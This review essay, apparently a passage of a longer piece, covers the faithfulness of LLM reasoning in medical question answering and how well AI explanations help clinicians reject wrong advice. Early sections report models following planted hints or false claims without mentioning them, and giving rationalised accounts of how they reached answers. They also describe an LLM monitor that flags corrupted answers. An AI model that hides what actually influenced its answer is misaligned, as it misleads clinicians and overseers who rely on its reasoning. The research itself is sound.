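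In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) gave three models 8,627 medical questions. They added either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct. Real patient records can contain similar errors, because a mistaken diagnosis can get copied from note to note until it looks like established history. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they also checked whether the answer shown to the user mentioned the added text.

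| Model | Chose the planted option after a false claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Answer didn't mention the claim | Answer didn't mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The models followed a bare assertion more often than a false claim, and mentioned it less. But the counts of answers that don't mention the planted text include answers it didn't change, and leaving out text that had no effect conceals nothing. Only 2% to 15% of the answers that omitted the false claim had chosen the planted option, compared with 61% to 88% of those that omitted the assertion. About half of all GPT-5.4's answers on the subset chose the asserted option without mentioning the assertion.

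An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added blunter hints, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed wrong hints about as often as the others. The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which may have missed subtle ones.

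Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated reasons mattered to their answers. Each model gave up to five reasons, each with a phrase quoted from the question. The researchers blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which the researchers took as a sign that many of the reasons were rationalisations.

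That conclusion seems too strong. One of their questions describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited disease. Deleting the mention of silver hair may leave enough evidence for the same diagnosis, even if the hair influenced the model. They also say that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares rates in groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT had originally got only 8 questions wrong, so correcting just a few produced a high rate, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, adds that the study was small and used only multiple-choice questions, whereas a doctor would usually get free text.

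The kind of hint matters as well. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, put seven kinds of misleading hint into 1,804 medical questions and tested seven models. The reasoning of one open model, QwQ-32B, scored up to 84% for acknowledging the hint, while GPT-4o's scored 20% to 30%. Scores averaged below 10% when the hint was hidden in structured data or presented as the model's own earlier answer. (The published formula leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all answers or only of those that the hint changed.)

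### Where the test came from

Turpin and colleagues developed an early version of this test in 2023, outside medicine. They arranged the options so that the correct answer was always in the same place, for example B, and then asked questions where it wasn't. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy then fell by up to 36% for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. When Afolabi and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, it had little effect, and the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time when it was wrong. Newer models may be less susceptible to this cue, at least on exam questions, but they are clearly still swayed by explicit hints.

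By 2025 many models had been trained to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic researchers tested whether this made their stated reasons more honest. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A separate study by Chua and Evans found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training. The training appears to help, but the rate for a single model can vary by 20 points between sets of hints.

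Stated reasons can also be wrong when nobody has planted anything. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers traced the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the network looked up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other features did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A medical model might similarly give the textbook criteria for melanoma, whatever had led it to that label.

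Developers nonetheless often treat a model's stated reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 papers on models that reason in steps. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the stated reasoning to show how the model worked.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes the reasons false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A network does a huge number of calculations at once, so any short explanation has to leave most of them out, but the reasons it gives may still have affected the answer. They applied other tests to explanations that had failed the hint test, and in some models more than half passed. One of these tests replaces the entire reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes.

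The researchers also asked the same question many times. They argue that if an explanation omits the hint only because it is brief, another attempt should sometimes include it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. Extra attempts barely increased mentions of hints hidden in formatting.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention of the hint 89% of the time even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning it. A doctor normally reads one explanation, so the relevant chance for her is 13%. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission isn't a falsehood, but it can be just as harmful to someone who has to judge the answer. A doctor could discount an answer if she knew the model was repeating an old entry in the patient's notes, but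 she has no reason to if the explanation mentions only the symptoms.

Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiments support both sides of this dispute. They took 40 pieces of reasoning in which the small DeepSeek model reached the planted answer without mentioning the planted text. They cut each one off at various points, attached the beginning to the same question without the planted text, and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more likely the model was to reach the planted answer. The written reasoning must therefore have influenced the answer, even though it left out the text that had steered it. When the planted text was a false clinical claim, the planted answer typically became more likely than not about a third of the way through the reasoning. When it was a bare assertion, this took nearly three quarters of the reasoning, although some of that delay may just reflect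 when models usually settle on an answer.

They then had another language model look for answers that the planted text had corrupted. When it read the full reasoning of an open model and had guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It never caught more than 32% when it saw only the final answers. This matters because companies usually withhold the full reasoning of their most capable models.

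## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

An explanation might help a doctor catch a model's mistakes even if it misdescribes the model, and a perfectly faithful one might not help. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving clinicians cases with known answers, making some of the AI's advice wrong, and showing explanations only some of the time. The important comparison is how often clinicians reject wrong advice with and without an explanation. A study that compares explained advice with no advice can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

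### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician read 17 short case descriptions, five with no advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had actually chosen the recommendations, and a third of them were wrong. For one patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which published guidelines don't favour for such patients. A clinician who read the case description carefully could have spotted the error.

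Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a placebo explanation, which was just a sentence attributing the recommendation to the patient's diagnostic codes. Others came with a list of four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed, similar to a feature attribution. The rest came with prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep. For each patient, five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose.

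Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. When the advice was wrong, they averaged 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo, 0.327 with the rules of thumb and 0.262 with the list of facts. Only the average with the list of facts was significantly lower than the average without advice.

With the list of facts, clinicians scored 0.036 below the comparison figure of 0.298, but this difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the list made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. The published margins of error are compatible with anything from a harm of about 0.10 to a benefit of about 0.03. There is stronger evidence that wrong advice lowered scores overall, and no sign that any of the explanations fully made up for it.

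McCradden (2021), in *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about the experiment, suggests why a list of facts might be persuasive. Clinicians choose a drug by combining medical evidence with what they know about the patient. A model that seems to do the same can appear to have made the whole clinical judgement, even if it has only predicted something narrower, such as how likely the patient is to stop taking the drug. McCradden also questions the scoring, because a "wrong" choice of treatment isn't like a wrong diagnosis. A patient may care more about one side effect than another, or be unable to afford the drug the specialists prefer.

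The scores are odd in other ways too. A clinician who followed every recommendation would have averaged 0.667, but clinicians with advice averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it. Even when the advice was right, they averaged 0.384, which was not a significant improvement. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants over two days, partly through social media, and gave each a $20 gift card. The low scores may reflect poor prescribing, reasonable disagreement with five experts, or people hurrying through an online survey, and it is hard to tell which.

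### A model that went by the patient's age

A larger experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested diagnosis, which depends less on the patient's preferences. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, and saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

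Each clinician assessed two patients unaided and six with an AI's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps as well and 231 to see none.

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps marked low bone density and other signs of age outside the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. On one X-ray, the heat map highlighted the bones of a patient who didn't have pneumonia, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. This is close to the case that advocates of explanations have in mind, because the explanation made a systematic fault in the model visible.

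Without the model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps, to about 62%, and by 9.1 points with them, to about 64%. The difference between those two results could be due to chance. If the maps had let clinicians recognise the bias and ignore the model, their accuracy should have returned to about 73%.

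Sarah Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand "what the explanation is communicating". A coloured collarbone is a warning only to clinicians who know that the map shows which parts of the image the model relied on and that pneumonia doesn't show up in the collarbone. They also have to resist the thought that the model may have detected something they can't see. Even if they reject the prediction, having read it may still influence their estimate.

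The main weakness is that each clinician saw only three biased predictions, all in an online survey. Biased predictions can also be correct, since a model that relies on age will sometimes be right by luck. But the experiment randomized whether advice came with an explanation, and it included far more clinicians than is usual in this field.

### A readable score for glaucoma

In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (2025), Gomez, Wang and colleagues tested the readable models that Rudin recommends, which neither of these experiments did. Their participants were 87 optometrists, who examine eyes in primary care and decide which patients need a specialist. The decision to refer a patient for glaucoma often rests on measurements, because the disease damages the optic nerve and can cause blindness but may cause no symptoms until late. The optometrists chose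 between referral within three months, referral within three to twelve months, and no referral for now.

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals*, an earlier preprint by Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes the design. Each optometrist assessed 20 real patients' records, five in each of four conditions. They worked first without AI. The other three conditions came in random order and gave them an unexplained recommendation, a recommendation plus the three inputs that mattered most according to SHAP, or a recommendation from a readable points score. The score starts at 470 and changes with each finding, and a total below 395 meant an urgent referral. One patient's total was 342. The researchers picked patients for whom the readable model and the black box gave the same recommendation, so differences in accuracy between the models couldn't affect the comparison. The AI was right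 about four of the five patients in each condition.

Optometrists' accuracy rose from 51% unaided to 60% with AI, though they would have scored 80% by copying it. Explanations didn't raise their accuracy further and left them less certain about when to trust the AI. The SHAP list made them more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and both kinds of explanation moved their answers closer to the AI's, an effect Gomez and colleagues call anchoring.

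AI support as a whole, explained or not, did better than no support. The preprint's title, which begins "Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals", is defensible only in that sense, and a reader who saw only the title would probably credit the explanations with the improvement. The second half of the title adds that the human-AI team did worse than the AI alone, and the later paper's title calls the explanations a dilemma.

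More worryingly, the preprint's figures suggest that optometrists accepted the AI's wrong advice at least as readily as its right advice. With AI support, they were right in 59.9% of cases and agreed with the AI in more than 76%. The AI was right in 80 of every 100 cases. If agreeing means choosing the same one of the three options, the optometrists agreed with it in at most 60 of those 80 cases (75%), because they were right in only about 60 overall. They must then have also agreed with it in at least 16 of the 20 cases in which it was wrong (80%). One possible reason is that the measurements of these patients, whom both models had misjudged, misled the optometrists too.

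The researchers measured overreliance with only one wrong recommendation per optometrist in each condition. Every optometrist began without AI, so practice may explain part of the rise from 51% to 60%, though not the differences between kinds of explanation. The researchers also used the date of a patient's later surgery as the correct answer, which is a reasonable but imperfect measure of urgency.

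### Changed confidence, unchanged answers

Explanations could also help by making a clinician less sure of a wrong answer, even if she doesn't change it. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) looked at both changes in answers and changes in confidence in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. They asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise inherited syndromes from photographs of children's faces, including some children without a syndrome. Each geneticist gave an answer, then saw the AI's prediction and answered again. Thirteen also saw a heat map and a score for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had mattered to the prediction. The other 18 saw only the prediction. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was wrong about a third of the time.

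Wrong predictions worsened answers by almost the same amount in both groups of geneticists, a net 21.3 percentage points without explanations and 20.5 with them. Right predictions improved answers by a net 19.0 points without explanations and 14.6 with them.

The results for confidence were different. On a scale from −2 to 2, a correct prediction raised confidence by 0.30 without explanations and by 0.41 with them. A wrong prediction lowered it by 0.06 without explanations and by 0.15 with them. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they are in the direction that helpful explanations should produce. They could matter in a clinic, where a geneticist who feels unsure can order a genetic test, while in the experiment she could only choose another syndrome.

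Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours on MRI scans also gained little from heat maps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

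If everyone read every scan and had only two grades to choose from, those figures would mean that the neurosurgeons changed about 18 of 875 readings after seeing the heat maps, roughly 12 or 13 for the better and 5 or 6 for the worse. They always saw the conditions in the same order, so a second look at the scan might explain some of the changes.

### Explanations that were deliberately wrong

Clinicians in these experiments may have ignored the explanations. One way to check is to replace the explanations with nonsense and see whether anything changes. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, with eight clinicians who chose insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

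In the main part of the study, each clinician assessed 40 cases without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, then with the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. The average error, measured against a specialist panel's recommended doses, was 1.14 units in the first round, 1.01 in the second and 0.89 in the third. The difference between the second and third rounds could be due to chance. Clinicians' average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. He et al. suggest that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, but their comparison of doses with and without explanations doesn't establish that.

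For ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanations so that the reported contributions were matched to the wrong factors. AI support then helped less and sometimes did harm, especially for less experienced clinicians. So the clinicians were responding to the content of the explanations.

This doesn't show that good explanations help clinicians reject bad advice. The doses in these ten cases were the AI's ordinary recommendations, and only the explanations were bad. A clinician who lost faith in the AI because of a nonsensical explanation may have rejected a good dose. The measure of benefit also combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician who gave the same dose but felt less sure of it could score worse, even though it is reasonable to feel less sure after a nonsensical explanation.

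Three specialists reviewed the genuine explanations, and the engineers adjusted the explanation method until its results agreed with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin had gone down and his blood glucose had gone up. According to the original explanation, this combination had lowered the recommended dose. The specialists considered this wrong, and the adjusted method showed the combination raising the dose instead. But the engineers had changed only the explanation method, not the model that recommended the dose. If the model had treated the rising glucose as a reason for less insulin, the adjusted explanation would have hidden a dangerous mistake.

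Clinicians who notice that an explanation conflicts with their own knowledge react in different ways. In interviews conducted mainly at a children's hospital in Toronto, researchers presented 16 people, all but one of them clinicians, with the case of a baby on a ventilator. A simulated model gave a 60% chance that the baby would manage without the breathing tube. The participants then saw seven displays meant to make the model easier to interpret, two of which contained contradictory information. Many assumed they must be mistaken if the explanation conflicted with what they knew, while others rejected the explanation.

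Some of the clinicians Lack and colleagues described also reacted in the first way. The Toronto interviews can't show how common either reaction is, because the researchers chose participants for variety and didn't score their decisions.

### No effect, or none that anyone could detect

"Explanations made no significant difference" can mean that researchers showed the effect was negligible, or that their experiment was too small to tell. For each experiment that reported both right and wrong advice, the table shows the change in accuracy compared with no AI, on a 100-point scale. For respiratory failure, "right" means the standard model and "wrong" means the biased one.

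| Task and explanation | Right advice alone | Right advice, explained | Wrong advice alone | Wrong advice, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants, facts from the history | +3.7 | +4.0 | −5.9 | −9.5 |
| Antidepressants, rules of thumb | +3.7 | +3.3 | −5.9 | −3.0 |
| Respiratory failure, heat maps | +2.9 | +4.4 | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Genetic syndromes, heat maps and region scores | +19.0 | +14.6 | −21.3 | −20.5 |

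Wrong advice did harm in every row, with or without an explanation. Adding an explanation had a much smaller effect, ranging from 3.6 points worse to 2.9 points better.

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heat maps did not mitigate the harm from biased models. Their best estimate is that the maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps might have made matters slightly worse or undone nearly two thirds of the harm. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that heat maps don't make a biased model safe, because clinicians who saw them still lost between 4.9 and 13.2 points.

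The geneticists' study rules out much less. Given the spread of its scores, explanations could have increased or reduced the drop in scores from wrong predictions by about 18 points. With a group of that size, the study could have missed the effect even if explanations had prevented almost all the errors those predictions caused.

If heat maps do recover 2.3 points, an experiment like the one on respiratory failure would need about 4,300 clinicians, more than nine times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Yet a difference of that size might be worth having. Taking the estimates at face value, the AI without heat maps does more good than harm only if at least 80% of its predictions come from the standard model rather than the biased one. With heat maps, the threshold falls to about 67%. Both figures could be well off, but they show why the lack of a statistically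 significant effect doesn't settle whether a hospital should display the maps.

The optometrists' study differs from these because it did detect an effect of explanations on wrong advice, and the effect was harmful.

### The quality of the wider evidence

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Thirty-three of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in 31 studies, moderate in 13 and low in 8. (These add up to 52, so they seem to have counted one study twice.) They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

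Of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions or accuracy, 23 reported a positive effect from explanations. But a count like this can easily include gains that came from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. For example, it includes the neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose by 6.0 points, 5.2 of them before they saw any heat map.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI had got wrong. Two found a benefit, one found no effect, one had mixed results and two found harm. Both studies that found a benefit used unusual formats that made clinicians weigh alternatives. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified. This is weak evidence about explanations unless the same clinicians would have resisted unexplained advice. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing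 possible breast cancer became less accurate as the AI's output grew more detailed.

Explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 studies. More trust is dangerous when the advice is wrong, so without a test of wrong advice it is unclear whether this finding counts in favour of explanations. Studies of acceptance have the same problem. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians deciding on blood products before surgery accepted advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation, but this is a good result only if the extra advice they accepted was correct.

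Clinicians' own impressions of an explanation may not be reliable. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they had understood an explanation.

Even the eight studies with a low risk of bias provide little evidence about rejecting wrong advice. One is a survey that didn't measure effects on diagnosis, and the largest, with 118 participants, tested people who weren't medical experts. The review also cites the geneticists' study as favourable to heat maps, but Sümer and colleagues say in that study that participants were sceptical of the explanations. The review also leaves out the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, a serious omission given its criticism of the lack of randomised trials.

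Some favourable results come from studies with weak designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images first without heat maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. However, they were seeing each image for the second time, and the study did not compare the heat maps with the AI's prediction alone. The heat maps missed or barely marked a lesion in only three to five cases, so the radiologists had few chances to show that they could reject a misleading heat map.

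Other studies address a better question but are also small. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* measures appropriate reliance, which most studies don't, in ten sonographers estimating the age of a pregnancy from scans. The AI's predictions, without explanations, reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. With ten participants, one person who trusts the AI unusually much or little can noticeably change the result.

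Experiments with radiologists have produced conflicting results. The chest X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues cite, found that heat maps made radiologists better at overruling wrong advice. But in an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms, neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numbers reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left the mammogram experiment out of their main synthesis because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand. That is a fair reason when judging an AI system, but hand-designed explanations may be an advantage when judging whether clinicians can use an explanation, because they rule out a bad explanation method as the cause of failure. More results are arriving, including a dermatology study with primary care physicians that DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does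 it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes.

### Vignettes and real patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from clinicians answering questions on a screen about patients they couldn't examine. These vignettes let researchers know the right answer and give wrong advice without harming anyone, but they also remove much of the information doctors use to catch mistakes. The staff interviewed in Toronto considered bedside examination their most reliable source of information. Clinicians who could listen to the patient's chest might have overruled the biased pneumonia model more often, with or without a heat map.

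Real practice could also make overreliance worse. Wrong advice was common in the experiments, making up one in five recommendations to the optometrists and one in three to the psychiatrists and the geneticists. With a system that is wrong once in fifty cases, doctors would go long stretches without seeing an error, and checking would seem pointless. They are also busier than study participants and may not read an explanation that takes a minute.

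Many systems show an explanation only when asked. The insulin system, for instance, puts it behind a button. One clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, said they might open an explanation if the AI's estimate of a patient's risk differed from their own. If the two matched, the clinician said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation". This habit saves time, but clinicians who have it won't read the explanation when they and the AI make the same mistake. Showing the explanation automatically may not be enough. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

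Their review found only four studies in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency doctors received an AI's predictions with heat maps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia. The model was accurate, but the doctors didn't change their diagnoses. The problem may have been underreliance, as with the Copenhagen dispatchers. Explanations can hardly help doctors reject wrong advice if they mostly ignore advice anyway. Another of the four, at three medical centres, reported better diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries with an explainable system.

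None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to see whether they got better at judging an AI's advice. The Toronto staff expected to learn from experience where a model tended to fail, and an explanation might help with that, for example by making a recurring shortcut easier to recognise. In the antidepressant experiment, Jacobs and colleagues prevented this kind of learning by labelling every recommendation as coming from a different model. A doctor who uses the same system for a year might learn to read its heat maps well or might stop looking at them.

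## Which explanations help, for whom and when?

In several experiments, clinicians did better when advice came with an explanation than when the same advice came without one. Experiments that focused on wrong advice rarely found this benefit. The explanations that did well tend to name or mark something clinicians can look at for themselves. But some of the studies that found a benefit gave no wrong advice, and others combined the results for right and wrong advice in their main finding, so the benefit may mean only that clinicians accepted good advice more often.

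### Dermatologists' own criteria

The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* names the criteria it found and outlines each one on the mole, so the dermatologist has much less to guess than with a heat map. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles, choosing criteria such as grey patterns or white lines from a fixed list and marking where each one appeared. A neural network learned to detect the criteria. The system reports melanoma if it finds at least two that point to melanoma, and only this final step is a readable rule.

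In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images alone, then with the system's labels, and finally with labels and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they got right, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the labels. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was about 12% higher than with labels alone, and their trust in the system was about 18% higher.

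When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, a difference that could also be due to chance. Across all images, agreement rose from 77.1% to 79.5%, and that rise probably wasn't due to chance. If the system labelled 81% of these images correctly, as it did on its test set, agreement with correct labels rose only from about 80% to 82%. This looks much like the invented example of the hundred moles, where users became more willing to accept any label.

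Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, tended to gain more from the explanations, though the relationship was weak. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with unexplained labels and lost the most when explanations were added. Perhaps someone who seldom looks for "pseudopods" at the edge of a mole can't tell whether the system has found any.

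In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) got a better result with an improved version. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed eight melanomas and eight harmless moles, and their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with labels alone and 82.7% with explanations. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Experience made no difference this time. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the new version did better partly because it showed only the explanation the system was most confident about, while the old one showed them all.

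Dermatologists always judged the images without explanations first, then judged the same images in the same order with explanations at least two weeks later. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, so memory is an unlikely cause of any improvement. But the dermatologists could also have improved through practice with the task.

The study doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the images the system got wrong, but a rough estimate is possible for the 25 dermatologists who took part on site. They agreed with the system in 342 of 400 cases without explanations and 355 with them, and they gave about nine more correct answers. Because there were only two possible labels, this implies a net increase of about 11 agreements when the system was right and about two when it was wrong. The group's whole gain in accuracy therefore came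 from accepting correct labels, though the gain was not statistically significant in this group alone.

The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With explanations, their eyes rested on an average of 17 points per case when they agreed with the system and 23 when they disagreed. The gap was similar without explanations. Dermatologists thus seem to look more closely when they disagree with the system.

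### Marks on a chest X-ray

A simpler explanation is a box around the part of the image that supports the diagnosis. In a randomised experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw these boxes. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Radiologists had made both kinds of explanation by hand.

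When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical cases. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. If both differences are real, physicians who see boxes would be correct more often overall unless the AI is wrong more than three quarters of the time. But no group received advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the boxes improved accuracy or the typical cases lowered it.

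Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice sooner, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. A box makes an answer quicker to check, but it may also tempt physicians not to check at all. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, warned against relying too much on the computer.

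It is less clear who benefited. When the AI's advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical cases only if the AI reported high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it reported low confidence. The boxes were tighter when confidence was high, and non-radiologists may have needed that precision. Radiologists may have needed a box mainly when they would otherwise have dismissed low-confidence advice. Both of these reasons are guesses, because each physician read only eight X-rays.

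Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared marked X-rays with unmarked ones in an experiment with 222 physicians, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Marks improved the diagnoses of emergency and internal-medicine physicians by 5.66% and those of radiologists by 3.41%. The radiologists' gain could be chance, although marks seemed to help them considerably on one difficult case. Because the two gains are close, this is modest evidence that less expert readers benefit more.

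All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a physician who trusted any advice with a mark on it would have scored well. The results therefore can't show whether marks help physicians catch incorrect advice.

### Explanations as a later check

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, varied when the help arrived as well as whether it came with explanations. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, on overnight recordings. The AI's suggestions appeared either from the start or only after the scorers had marked the recording themselves. As a later check, explained suggestions improved the match between scorers' marks and the reference by about 30% compared with unexplained ones. (This is a median.)

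The scorers behind that striking figure worked on a different patient's recording in each condition. The AI had missed 11 of 209 arousals in the recording they checked with explanations, and 45 of 290 in the one they checked without. About four in ten of its suggestions were false in both recordings. Discarding a false suggestion is probably easier than noticing a missed arousal, so the recording with explanations gave scorers a better starting point. They also always used the version without explanations first. Kraft and colleagues adjust for the AI's overall score on each recording, but two recordings with similar scores can contain different kinds of mistake.

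The AI was trained on the same reference standard, so scorers who went along with its suggestions would tend to look better. The 30% figure combines right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell from it how often scorers rejected the wrong ones.

Besides feature attributions, the explained version showed scorers a curve of the AI's confidence, the threshold for reporting an arousal and the most likely moment of onset. Across all the recordings in the study, breathing movements and pulse had the highest attributions, although the scoring rules require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. A scorer checking a suggestion will look at the brain waves, so a marked moment is probably more useful for that than a ranking of channels.

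### When checking is easier than solving

This fits a general account of why explanations often fail. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the user verify that the AI's answer is correct. Describing how the AI reasoned may not help with this. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, so better explanation methods can help only to a limited extent.

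*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh effort against benefit when they choose whether to do a task themselves, accept an AI's answer, or use its explanation to check the answer. When the researchers made the task harder, people used the explanations more and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only predictions. Overreliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's wrong answers, rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when the researchers offered a bonus for doing the task properly. They conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice.

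In a simple version of this reasoning, checking is worth the effort if

chance that the AI is wrong × share of its mistakes that checking catches × cost of a mistake > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking catches 60% of its mistakes, and each mistake is as bad as losing half an hour of work. Checking then saves the equivalent of 1.8 minutes per case on average, so a ten-second check is worthwhile but a five-minute one isn't. Medical mistakes are often far worse than losing half an hour. But a doctor who hasn't seen the AI fail for months may estimate its error rate at close to zero.

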